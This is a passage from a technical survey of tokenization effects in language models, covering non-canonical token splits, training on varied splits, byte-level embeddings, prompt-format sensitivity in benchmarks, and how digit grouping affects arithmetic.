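Phantom edits do occur, but the evidence does not fully support the explanation for them. In Gemma 3 4B, 72% of them replaced one token with one other token, mostly the same word with or without its leading space. Such pairs match only if one ignores the space, so they are not two tokenizations of exactly the same string. The brackets could produce many of these replacements without any attempt at an edit, because a word directly after an opening bracket has no space before it, while the same word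 in running text does. A model that copies the word and drops the bracket will therefore often change its token.

In a further experiment, Ayoobi and colleagues blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits and reran the trials. Phantom edits fell to between 0 and 5% of trials, and most models also copied fewer words unchanged. Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models could already do the task, and that the easy option of using alternative tokens had hidden this ability. But blocking the tokens that spell the old word makes that word harder to write, so replacements would increase whether the model had mistaken one split for another or had failed to follow the instruction.

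Cases like "unbelievable" are harder to explain as simple copying, because a copy would normally use the word's single token. About a fifth of the phantom edits in Gemma 3 4B used more tokens than the input, and only 2% used fewer.

### Reading odd splits and writing them

Models that read odd splits this well are still very unlikely to write them. This causes the errors at the end of a prompt, where the right continuation would complete a non-canonical sequence. Both findings can hold because a model can assign a high probability to a good response after an odd split in the input, yet assign a low probability to the odd split itself given the text before it.

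Every training example uses the canonical tokenization, so training pushes the probability of all other splits of a string towards zero. But it doesn't teach the model to misread those splits. The model already has to assemble many ordinary words from pieces, and it can apply the same process to pieces it has never seen together.

The probability of writing a non-canonical split is small at each step, but the chance of at least one grows with the length of the text. Vieira and colleagues measured how much better a model fits ordinary text when they remove all non-canonical sequences and scale up the probabilities of the rest. For Llama 3.2 1B, the gain was about 1.5 bits per text. This implies that about 2⁻¹·⁵, or 35%, of the texts the model would write without a prompt are canonical from start to finish. The figure is approximate, partly because their test for canonical sequences is occasionally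 wrong.

Instruction-tuned models also produce non-canonical splits, especially outside English. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) gave models the same prompts many times and looked for identical answers with different token counts. In one case, Qwen2.5 7B translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into the same German text twice, once in 26 tokens and once in 28. A customer paying by the token would have paid 7.7% more for the longer version. Across four kinds of task in German, 5% to 29% of answers from a Llama and a Qwen model contained a non-canonical split.

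Even rare mistakes can produce such rates. Chatzi and colleagues prove that once a BPE sequence becomes non-canonical, adding tokens cannot make it canonical again, so one odd split makes the whole answer non-canonical. If each token had a 0.2% chance of introducing such a split, about 26% of 150-token answers would be non-canonical.

Once a non-canonical split has appeared in the text, the model tends to repeat it. In longer German translations by an OpenAI model, when a word first appeared in a non-canonical split, all its later occurrences had the same split in 88% of cases. The model had been very unlikely to produce that split before it appeared in the text. A base model given a whole prompt split into single characters is a more extreme case, which fits its tendency to continue with equally odd-looking text.

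These splits seem to do little harm to the answers. Chatzi and colleagues took German answers containing an odd split and had the model continue from that point, both freely and with only canonical tokens allowed. In maths, the Llama model was right 37% of the time with either method, and the Qwen model was right 63% of the time when unrestricted and 62% with only canonical tokens.

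## Training models on varied tokenizations

A model normally trains on only one split of each string, which is the usual explanation for its trouble with other splits. If this explanation is right, a model that trains on several splits of the same string should be less sensitive to which one it gets. Several teams have trained models this way, although the first teams did so to improve translation rather than to test the explanation.

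### Drawing a new split each time

Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, trained translation systems on a freshly drawn split of each sentence at every step. For each pair of sentences, the training maximizes an average over splits:

E[log P(y | x)],

where x is a random tokenization of the source sentence and y a random tokenization of its translation. In effect this enlarges the training data without any new text. Standard BPE returns only one split, so Kudo built a different tokenizer, which gives every vocabulary entry a probability and draws likelier splits more often.

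Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, showed that BPE can supply the variety itself. At each step, their program lists the merges that are currently possible, ignores each with probability p (usually 0.1), and applies the earliest-learned merge among the rest. It stops when no merge is left. Here is one pass over ␣low, using the toy vocabulary from the first section:

1. The word starts as ␣, l, o, w. The possible merges are ␣ + l and o + w. The program happens to ignore the first, so it applies the second and gets ␣, l, ow.
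2. Now only ␣ + l is possible. It survives this time, which gives ␣l, ow.
3. Only ␣l + ow is possible. The program ignores it, has nothing left to apply, and stops.

The result is [8, 9] instead of the usual [10]. Multiplying the chances along every route gives the complete distribution for p = 0.1:

| Sequence | Tokens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| [10] | ␣low | 0.802 |
| [8, 6, 7] | ␣l, o, w | 0.090 |
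| [8, 9] | ␣l, ow | 0.089 |
| [0, 4, 6, 7] | ␣, l, o, w | 0.010 |
| [0, 4, 9] | ␣, l, ow | 0.009 |

The word keeps its usual token four times out of five and takes 1.32 tokens on average. In real text, Provilkov and colleagues measured sequences about 1.25 times longer than usual. The method also samples splits unevenly, with one of the two three-token splits ten times as likely as the other.

The models trained with BPE-dropout but translated with ordinary BPE. In twelve translation tasks, this raised BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation, by 0.5 to 2.4 points over models that used ordinary BPE throughout. The gains were largest with little training data, but on noisy source text they reached 2 points even when data was plentiful.

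With standard BPE, a model trained to translate English into French on 16 million sentence pairs scored 34.4. Varying the tokenization of only the English source raised the score to 34.8, but varying both sides lowered it to 33.7. So the model benefited from reading English split in many ways, but did worse when it also had to write French split in many ways. Pretraining a language model can't separate the two so easily, because the model learns to predict the same text it reads.

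### Splitting tokens after encoding

Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) simplified the procedure for language models in *StochasTok*. Their program encodes the text as usual, picks a token at random and, if possible, replaces it with two vocabulary tokens that spell the same string. It repeats this a set number of times, by default once for every ten tokens. The method works with any tokenizer and, because it adds nothing to the vocabulary, with models that are already trained.

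A model with 50 million parameters was pretrained on web text with split tokens, then fine-tuned with ordinary tokens on spelling questions, such as which of four words ends in "ad". It soon answered almost perfectly, but models pretrained with standard BPE or BPE-dropout did not. An existing model gained the same ability after 2,000 further steps of pretraining on split tokens, following an ordinary run of 30,000 steps.

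The fine-tuning used only ordinary tokens, so the model must have learned about spelling from the varied splits in pretraining. This supports the idea described earlier that models learn spelling partly from inconsistent tokenization.

Sims and colleagues also gave two models the prompt "The chef sighed and put the", split into tokens in six different ways. The ordinary model produced six different continuations, including "knife in his mouth". The model trained on varied splits continued with "dish on the table" five of the six times. In a separate experiment, models were trained to add multi-digit numbers. The one trained with StochasTok became nearly perfect, even on questions split by three methods not used in its training, whereas a model trained on single characters failed whenever the question was split into larger pieces.

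### How much of the sensitivity disappears

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the same kind of spelling question with LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. They then tested the model on the questions split into tokens at random.

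They also proposed other ways of drawing splits, because StochasTok can't reach all of them. For example, it can't divide "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary to serve as an intermediate step. Their Uniform-K method chooses with equal probability among all splits of the whole input at a given distance from the usual one.

| Splits used in fine-tuning | Splits added per token | Accuracy with usual tokens (%) | Change with random splits (points) |
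|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tokens only | 0 | 94.0 | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8 | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8 | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8 | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2 | −0.6 |

Training on sufficiently varied tokenizations almost eliminates the accuracy lost to random splits, without lowering accuracy on ordinary input. This is what the explanation predicts. However, the task is favourable because the training questions use only the 1,000 most common English words, and splitting words into smaller pieces reveals the letters being tested.

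The equivalence is also less complete than the table suggests. Steger and colleagues ran a search that starts from the usual split and repeatedly moves to whichever nearby split most favours a wrong answer. This lowered the ordinarily fine-tuned model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%. The model trained with Uniform-K held up better but still fell to 69.6%. It had learned to handle typical splits, but the search could still find some that caused errors.

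Another of their experiments complicates the explanation. They left Llama 3.1 8B's weights unchanged and put ten solved examples before each question. The model answered 70.3% of randomly split spelling questions correctly when the examples had ordinary tokens, and 81.8% when the examples were split too. On easy science questions the gain was smaller, from 71.3% to 74.0%. Against the adversarial search, five split examples raised accuracy from 18.8% to 50.4%.

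Ten examples are too few to teach a model how thousands of words break into pieces, so it must have learned much of this already, and the examples probably prompted it to use what it had learned. The sensitivity therefore seems to come partly from how the model responds to unfamiliar-looking input, and only partly from equivalences it never learned.

### Training in English, testing in other languages

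Ghosh and Jyothi, whose multilingual tests appear in the previous section, tried LoRA as a remedy. They trained the model on 1,116 English science questions, using either up to 30 identical copies of each question or 30 copies tokenized in different ways, from the usual tokens to single characters. They then tested the model on translated questions in all the languages they studied.

| Training | Usual tokens (%) | Random split (%) | One token per character (%) | Relative loss from random splits (%) |
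|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 71.8 | 66.0 | 8.5 |
| 30 identical copies | 81.2 | 73.7 | 67.9 | 9.4 |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 8.6 |

Training on English alone helped the other languages, and Ghosh and Jyothi call the method an effective mitigation. But accuracy rose by about as much on ordinary tokens as on random splits, so the relative loss is unchanged. Training on identical copies, which contain no unusual splits, produced nearly two thirds of the gain on random splits, so most of the improvement seems to come from practice at answering science questions. The loss grew with identical copies but not with varied splits, which also slightly reduced the loss on single characters, from 16.0% to 15.5%.

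Sensitivity nearly disappeared in the study by Steger and colleagues but hardly changed in the other. Steger and colleagues used 10,000 questions and a learning rate 40 times higher, so their model changed more. Their model was also tested on the same kind of question and in the same language as in training. Learning that "ga" and "ther" make "gather" is little help with Hungarian. If much of the missing knowledge concerns particular tokens, training in English could not supply it for other languages, and a fair test would need training on varied splits in every language.

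### Edits that change the text

These results concern different splits of the same string. Users more often change the string itself, with a typo or an odd abbreviation, and the evidence on such edits is mixed. The improvement on noisy translations is encouraging. But Steger and colleagues also pretrained the 50-million-parameter model with one added split for every two tokens and tested it on TokSuite's questions, which contain many such edits. With ordinary encoding, its overall accuracy was 36.2%, slightly lower than the 37.5% for the same model pretrained on the usual tokens.

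The overall figure combines large gains and losses. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 41.5% on questions with keyboard errors and from 35% to 50% on historical spellings, but fell from 58.5% to 41.5% on contractions. These percentages suggest that each category has only about 40 questions, so a 12-point change is about five questions, which is too few to show which edits benefit.

### The cost in ordinary text

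Pretraining on varied splits makes a model worse at predicting ordinarily encoded text, a problem that fine-tuning can avoid. In the same small model, perplexity on such text rose from 29.8 to 53.1, while perplexity on text with the same rate of random splits as in training fell from 475 to 30.3.

Much of the increase on ordinary text is unavoidable, because the model has to share its probability among several splits of each word. A rough calculation shows how much. One added split for every two tokens leaves about two thirds of the original tokens whole. A model that predicted the text exactly as well as before would therefore give the whole token only two thirds of its former probability, which multiplies perplexity by 1.5:

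29.8 × 1.5 ≈ 45.

The true figure should be a little lower, because some tokens can't be split. The measured 53 is higher still, so the model also seems to have learned the text itself less well. One reason may be that splitting tokens makes sequences longer. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so if every step covered the same number of tokens, the model with split tokens saw up to a third less text.

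Accuracy on standard tests also fell, from 37.8% to 33.0% on easy science questions and from 66% to 61% on COPA, the two-option test. Steger and colleagues' claim that varied training preserves accuracy therefore holds for their fine-tuning but not for pretraining at this rate. Sims and colleagues report no loss on standard benchmarks at their default of one split for every ten tokens, where the same calculation predicts a factor of only 1.1.

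A model that learns to write split words as well as read them may use more tokens for the same answer. Provilkov and colleagues did not see longer translations, but they generated them with beam search, which favours the most probable sequences. They note that text sampled at random follows the training data more closely. Fine-tuning mostly avoids the extra tokens because developers can split words in the question and leave the answer in its usual tokens.

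### Varied splits and the end of a prompt

DeepSeek applies the same idea to prompts that stop inside a token. During training, it randomly splits tokens that combine punctuation with a line break. The company has not published a comparison with the same model trained without the splitting.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the splitting should help, but not fully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line break follows a full stop 20% of the time, and that training splits a tenth of the combined tokens. After a separate full stop, the model will then learn to expect a line break with probability

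0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024.

That is better than zero, but far from the correct 0.2. Only splitting every combined token would remove the bias, and then the combined token would never be used.

Training on varied tokenizations works much better when the text has almost only one possible continuation. In the "natural language processin" example from Xu and colleagues, the model assigned " processing" nearly 60,000 times the probability of the pair " process", "in". If training had split just one " processing" in a thousand into " process", "in" and "g", the probability of "g" after "in" should rise from 0.002 to about 0.98. But random splitting would have to produce that split often enough for the model to learn it. The exact repairs described earlier correct both kinds of case without retraining.

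### Putting the spelling into the embedding

Varied splits make a model work out spelling from examples. Rabe, Clymo and Dong, in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, supply it directly. Their model learns one vector for each of the 256 possible bytes, in addition to the usual vector for each token. The embedding of a token t is the average of its own vector and a combination of its first 16 bytes:

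e(t) = ½ [ e_tok(t) + (1/α) Σ Rᵢ e(bᵢ) ].

Here bᵢ is the i-th byte, Rᵢ is a rotation that marks its position in the token, and α keeps the two parts about equally large. The token sequence stays the same length, and the extra computation is negligible.

The researchers trained pairs of models, with and without the byte vectors, on the same data in the same order. In the largest pair, with about 800 million parameters, the byte vectors lowered the average loss per token on test text from 2.912 to 2.897. Across model sizes, the improvement was equivalent to about 8% of the training computation. It did not shrink when the researchers trained a smaller pair on ten times as much data.

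Accuracy at counting a letter in a word rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither model ever spelled a word backwards correctly. Leaving out the position marks hardly changed the score on the test text (2.899), so the benefit there came mostly from which letters a token contains rather than their order. A version with byte vectors but no separate token vectors scored 2.915, almost as good as the ordinary model. At this scale, spelling seems able to largely replace separately learned embeddings, which critics of tokenization consider a basic obstacle.

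Byte vectors should bring some variants of a word closer together. "Hello" and " Hello" now share five byte vectors, although the space shifts each by one position. But "H" and "h" are still different bytes, and a typo still splits a word into different tokens, which the model has to reassemble.

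## Spaces and separators in benchmark prompts

The benchmarks used to compare language models need a prompt format as well as questions. The format includes where the spaces go, how the options are labeled and what separates the examples. These choices can change a model's score even when the questions stay the same. For two of these choices, researchers have measured the effect closely enough to ask whether tokenization causes it.

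### The space before the answer letter

A multiple-choice prompt often ends with "Answer:". The evaluation software then checks which of the letters A to D the model considers the most likely next token. A space belongs between the colon and the letter, and the software can put it in either of two places. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares them. With D as the answer, the Llama 3.1 tokens are:

| Convention | End of the prompt | Token that the software scores |
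|---|---|---|
| Space in the prompt | "Answer", ":", " " | "D" (number 35) |
| Space with the letter | "Answer", ":" | " D" (number 423) |

The complete text is "Answer: D" in both cases, so any difference in score is a tokenization artifact in the strict sense. Only the second token sequence is canonical. The first prompt ends in a stray space, like the one that disrupted GPT-2's completion of the proverb. Both conventions are common in published research.

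The researchers tested 15 openly available models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions in its test set, and on five other benchmarks. On MMLU, every model scored higher with the space attached to the letter, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. But the gains were small, from 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, with an average of about 1. The paper's headline figure of 11% comes from one model on one benchmark, where Qwen 2.5 72B gained 11.7 points. (The text names the benchmark as HellaSwag, but the detailed results show the jump, from 63.3% to 75.0%, on TruthfulQA.)

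Even a small shift can reorder models with similar scores. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B on MMLU by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% when the space was attached to the letter.

The choice also affects calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. About 70% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 7.4 points to 1.7 when the space moved to the letter. The gap shrank for 12 of the 15 models, but for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct it grew from 3.9 to 4.9.

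A loss of one point may seem mild compared with what happened to the proverb. It is probably this small because the software compares only the four letters with one another. If the stray space makes all four a thousand times less likely, their ranking stays the same, and so does the answer.

The usual tokenization after "Answer:" seems to matter more than whether the answer token matches the list of options. The list contains "D" without a space, which is a reasonable argument for leaving the space in the prompt, since the model can then answer with the same token. *Mind the Gap* tests this by adding a space before each letter in the list, so that " D" becomes the matching token. If matching mattered most, the advantage of " D" should have grown, but for Llama 3.1 8B it shrank from 2.5 points to 1.4.

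Using numbers as labels avoids the problem because the Llama 3.1 tokenizer always separates a space from a digit. Both conventions therefore produce the same tokens, and the 8B model scored 62.2% with either. Letting the model reason in writing before it answered also reduced the gain, to 0.5 points, which was not significant.

Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *Lost in Space*, found a similar effect in software that forces a model's answer into a fixed format. They had eight models judge pairs of texts and allowed only certain answers. When Llama 3.1 8B rated the similarity of "train" and "underground" from 1 to 5, its rating depended on whether the permitted answers began with a space. Overall, the leading space improved performance by 5 to 10%, although it made no difference for the two Phi models.

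This case is less clear because a space at the start of an answer does change the text, even if nobody notices it. A line break before the answer also helped, and with it in place, adding the space made no significant difference. The models may work better with some kind of whitespace where a reply begins.

### The character between worked examples

Many benchmark prompts contain a few worked examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 separators between these examples, consisting of a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. The table shows the MMLU results for four instruction-tuned models. For the last two columns, the prompts also stated which character separates the examples. The researchers did not test Gemma with these prompts.

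| Model | Best separator (%) | Worst separator (%) | Spread (points) | Average (%) | Average, separator named (%) | Spread, separator named (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | line break, 52.0 | &, 33.7 | 18.3 | 39.8 | 42.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | !, 65.0 | $, 40.1 | 25.0 | 49.7 | 63.9 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | !, 60.2 | ?, 30.8 | 29.4 | 43.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | !, 80.2 | ), 64.2 | 16.1 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 16.5 |

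The paper's abstract describes the variation as ±23%, but the figures are gaps between the best and the worst of 30 separators, not 23 points in each direction. These gaps are still many times larger than the usual effect of the space before the answer letter.

In Su and colleagues' full MMLU results, when the three smaller models all use the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with the other five. Llama 3.1 8B never leads. These results show that the choice of separator can change which model leads, a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that it can put any model in the lead.

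Larger models aren't reliably less sensitive. Llama 3.1 70B had a slightly smaller spread than the 8B version on MMLU, but a larger one on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge (40 points compared with 29).

Naming the separator in the prompt raised the average score of all three models tested, and Qwen gained 14 points on MMLU. But it hardly narrowed the spread in scores across separators for either Llama model.

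OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, 45.6 points, but this may be due to how its answers were scored. For the open models, the software could compare the probabilities of the answer letters. OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities needed for this, so a program had to extract the answer from the text GPT-4o wrote. Its accuracy was 33% with question marks and 49% with colons, but between 61% and 79% with every other separator. In the two worst cases, the program may often have failed to find the answer.

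Unreadable answers can dominate a benchmark's results. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested four models with five prompt formats, one of which required the answer in JSON, a standard data format, with no other text. Under that format, Microsoft's Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with a marker for a block of code. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the model's replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Across all combinations of model, task and format, accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the share of readable answers. Part of this correlation is automatic, because an unreadable answer counts as wrong.

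Mehta also checked whether prompt length in tokens caused the difference between formats. The best and worst formats differed by an average of 39.1 points overall and 39.4 points when the prompts had nearly equal numbers of tokens, so length was not the cause. However, two prompts with the same number of tokens can still be split differently.

### A diagnostic procedure

In the study of separators, unlike that of the answer letter, the text itself changes. A model might treat a line break and a hash sign differently because of how people use them, even if each is a single token and every other token stays the same. Su and colleagues counted separators in a public instruction-tuning dataset and found that the line break was by far the most frequent. That could explain why it works well, but not why "!" worked even better for three of the four models.

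Three steps can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the split:

1. Keep the text fixed, change how it is split into tokens, and measure the change in accuracy.
2. Change the text but keep all the other tokens intact, and measure again.
3. Compare the two changes.

The second step needs care, as the published settings of Su and colleagues show. They put the separator directly between one example's answer and the next question, as in "B#Which". GPT-4o's pretokenization rules, for example, treat "#Which" as one pretoken, and BPE may split it in a way that breaks up "Which". After a line break, "Which" is a pretoken of its own.

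Suppose, for illustration, that a tokenizer splits "#Which" into "#W" and "hich". There are then three sequences to test:

| Sequence | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, line break, Which | "B", line break, "Which" |
| B | B#Which | "B", "#", "Which" |
| C | B#Which | "B", "#W", "hich" |

An ordinary experiment compares only A and C. Adding B divides the total effect into two parts:

accuracy(C) − accuracy(A) = [accuracy(B) − accuracy(A)] + [accuracy(C) − accuracy(B)].

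The first bracket is the effect of replacing one symbol with another. The second is the effect of splitting the same text differently, and only this effect is strictly a tokenization artifact. If the model's learned associations with "#" cause the drop in accuracy, most of the drop will appear in the first bracket.

B is non-canonical, so the model may do worse on it merely because it is unfamiliar. Researchers could avoid this by choosing separators that the tokenizer already keeps apart from the next word, which makes B and C identical. They could also add a line break after every separator and check whether the spread shrinks.

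### Applying the procedure

Moving the space before the answer letter from one token to another leaves the text the same, so the whole effect comes from tokenization. For Llama 3.1 8B, this changed accuracy by 2.5 points. *Mind the Gap* also reports the effect of changing the text itself for this model. Shuffling the options moved accuracy by about 1 point between the best and worst orders, while putting the options before the question lowered it from 61.5% to 44.5%. The paper makes this comparison for only one model.

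Only the total effect of the separators is known, because Su and colleagues published no token sequences and did not test different splits of the same prompt. They did find that when Llama 3.1 8B looked up a key in a list of examples, separating the examples with line breaks instead of spaces increased its attention to the right key by 25%. This shows that the separator affects attention, but not whether tokenization is responsible. A space can also change how the next word is tokenized, so the experiment may have changed both the symbol and the split.

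Other evidence suggests that changes in how words are split into tokens explain only a small part of the separator effect. When Zheng and colleagues randomly split an entire prompt into finer pieces, Llama 3.1 8B lost about 12% of its score on average. Changing from the best separator to the worst lowered the same model's MMLU score by 35%. The benchmarks differ, but a separator can change only how the text next to it is split, and it would be surprising if splitting a few words differently did more damage than splitting all of them.

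Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on a public set of instructions, once with the usual chat format and once with random separators in it. They report that the random separators didn't help. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the model's MMLU scores for the 30 separators ranged only from 57.0% to 58.1%, so there was little sensitivity left to remove. Llama 3.2 has the same tokenizer as Llama 3.1, whose 8B model had a spread of 18 points, so a model can evidently score consistently despite what the separators do to the tokens. Su and colleagues don't give the 3B model's spread before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning reduced it.

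In other tasks, separators can matter mainly because they change how the text is split into tokens. In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024), models counted how often a letter appeared in a string. By default, BPE grouped neighbouring letters into one token. Placing spaces or commas between the letters improved accuracy by 13 to 40%. Accuracy was highest when each letter was its own token, separate from the spaces and commas, which suggests that the gain came from the tokenization rather than the added punctuation.

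### Comparing token changes with accuracy across formats

If tokenization caused most format effects, the formats that changed the tokens most should also change accuracy most. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. Seven models that accept both images and text answered the same multiple-choice questions about images, each written in 48 formats. The formats combined four kinds of label (such as A, a, 1 and I), four ways of punctuating the label, and three separators between options.

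The number of tokens in a label and its punctuation had only a small and inconsistent effect on accuracy. Whether the label remained a separate token often mattered much more. For example, a tokenizer may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A" never appears in the list of options, even though the model has to answer with it. The table compares formats that fuse at least one label with its punctuation against formats that fuse none, and gives the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the fused and plain tokens.

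| Model | Similarity of fused and plain tokens | Average change in accuracy with fused labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.03 | −43.4 |
| LLaVA-OV | 0.27 | −30.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.26 | −18.3 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.01 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.24 | +0.9 |
| Phi-4 | 0.61 | +4.2 |

The seventh model, Gemma 3, kept every label separate in all 48 formats, and its accuracy varied least. Rosenthal and colleagues take this as evidence that a well-designed tokenizer can prevent much of the sensitivity. However, this evidence comes from only one model, and its small version answered only about a third of the questions correctly on one dataset, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

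The two Qwen models make a more informative comparison because their tokenizers split ordinary text in the same way and their fused tokens are about equally similar to the plain ones. Yet fused labels badly hurt the older model's accuracy and did not hurt the newer one's. Fusing a label with its punctuation can therefore cause difficulty, but whether accuracy falls depends on what the model has learned to do with the fused token.

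These results don't separate the effect of tokenization from the effect of the text itself, since the formats that fuse labels also use different punctuation. Rosenthal and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would encode "(", "A" and ")" as separate tokens and compare the result with the usual tokenization of "(A)". They did find differences that fused tokens can't explain. Two of the models did better when the labels were names of Greek letters, each a single token, than when they were numbers or Roman numerals.

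Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured how far different edits to a prompt moved the model's internal vectors. Edits that shifted many tokens out of alignment moved the vectors further than replacing one token with a synonym and leaving the others in place. In another comparison, typing errors had a larger effect than changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, which had a larger effect than paraphrases.

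Liu and Chu attribute the effect of typing errors to how the errors break up tokens. The ranking fits that explanation, but typing errors also damage the text, and some of the edits that shifted tokens also reordered the prompt. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters. This comparison measured distances inside the model, not accuracy, and a large internal shift doesn't necessarily change the answer.

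## How numbers are split into digits

A number such as 8492079913 is too rare to have its own token, so a tokenizer has to split it. The position of the splits can matter more than in a word, because a digit's value depends on its place and written addition works only if digits with the same place value line up.

### Four schemes

Most tokenizers use a pretokenization rule to determine how runs of digits are split. Older ones had no such rule and left the merges to BPE, which split numbers irregularly. For example, 710 may get its own token while 711 does not (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). In GPT-2's vocabulary, only 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999 are single tokens, according to *Convergent Evolution* (2026).

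The table shows the four schemes and some of the models that use them, with spaces marking the token boundaries. It draws on a list by Singh and Strouse from early 2024, a newer list in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026), and the overview in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

| Scheme | Tokens for 8492079913 | Models |
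|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | 8 4 9 2 0 7 9 9 1 3 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma 1 to 3, Qwen |
| Groups of up to three from the left | 849 207 991 3 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, gpt-oss, Llama 3 |
| Groups of three from the right | 8 492 079 913 | Arcee Trinity |
| Merges left to BPE | depends on the vocabulary | GPT-3, GPT-J, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo |

Baeumel and colleagues also list OLMo 2, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 as having multi-digit tokens, but their list doesn't show whether digits are grouped from the left or the right. The way recent Claude models split numbers is not public, so *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) could give only token counts for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

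Grouping digits from the left is easiest to implement, because a pattern that matches up to three digits takes the first three it finds. To group from the right, the tokenizer must find the end of the number before it makes the first cut. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that they first used a single pattern that looks ahead to the end of the number, but it could take minutes to tokenize one text with very long strings of digits. They replaced it with three steps, which limit each run to 510 digits, cut off the one or two leading digits, and divide the rest into threes. They chose grouping from the right because of Singh and Strouse's findings.

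### A sum in both groupings

The sum 8492079913 + 4877278482 = 13369358395 shows why the direction might matter. Grouped from the right, the tokens form the columns of ordinary addition, with three digits in each column instead of one:

| | Billions | Millions | Thousands | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 8 | 492 | 079 | 913 |
| Second number | 4 | 877 | 278 | 482 |
| Carry from the column to the right | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
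| Answer | 13 | 369 | 358 | 395 |

The units add up to 1395, which gives 395 and a carry of 1. Every answer token comes from the two tokens above it and a carry.

Grouped from the left, the two addends still line up with each other, but the answer has one digit more than either of them, which shifts its groups:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 | 207 | 991 | 3 |
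| Second number | 487 | 727 | 848 | 2 |
| Result of each column, with carries | 1336 | 935 | 839 | 5 |
| Answer | 133 | 693 | 583 | 95 |

The last two rows have the same digits but different boundaries. To write 693, the model has to take the 6 from the end of the first column and the 93 from the start of the second.

With groups from the left, the value of a token also depends on the length of the whole number. In 8492079913, the token 849 stands for 849 times ten million. In 849207991 it stands for 849 times a million. One more digit or a few commas can change every group:

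| Text | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 8492079913 | 849 207 991 3 | 8 492 079 913 |
| 1 added in front | 184 920 799 13 | 18 492 079 913 |
| 5 added at the end | 849 207 991 35 | 84 920 799 135 |
| Commas added | 8 , 492 , 079 , 913 | 8 , 492 , 079 , 913 |

When digits are grouped from the left, adding a 5 at the end doesn't change the first three groups, but each now represents ten times as much. The commas make both groupings the same, because each comma is a separate token and no group of digits can cross it.

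### Forcing the groups with commas

Singh and Strouse used this last property in the first controlled study of the question. OpenAI's interface accepted text but not tokens, so they varied the split indirectly, by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same additions with and without commas. The addends had seven to nine digits, and each prompt began with up to eight solved examples in the same format.

With eight examples, GPT-3.5 solved 75.6% of the problems without commas and 97.8% with them. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the figures were 84.4% and 98.9%.

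Commas might raise accuracy because numbers with commas are common in training data, rather than because they change the tokens. The researchers therefore tried spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places. Accuracy was about as high as with commas, even though a number such as 8#302#080 must be rare in training data. Commas also lengthen the prompt, which gives the model more computation before it answers. To test whether this explained the improvement, the researchers added spaces around the plus and equals signs, or placed separators so that the digits were grouped from the left. Neither change raised accuracy to the level reached with digits grouped from the right, and separators that grouped digits from the left often lowered it.

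In a larger set of addition problems written without commas, GPT-3.5 solved about 94% when the answer had as many digits as one of the addends, but only 8.25% when it had more digits than both. In nearly all the failures on these longer answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference.

The worked sum suggests a reason. The shift first matters at the fourth digit of the answer, the 6 of 1336, which belongs to the first column but has to go into the second token. Singh and Strouse also attribute the failures to misaligned groups, though they don't identify the mechanism inside the model.

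Later versions of GPT-3.5 had the same weakness. The gap was smaller in GPT-4 and shrank further in its June 2023 version, but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models can better overcome the grouping and that GPT-4 Turbo was smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI had not published the sizes, so this is a guess.

### Changing only the tokens

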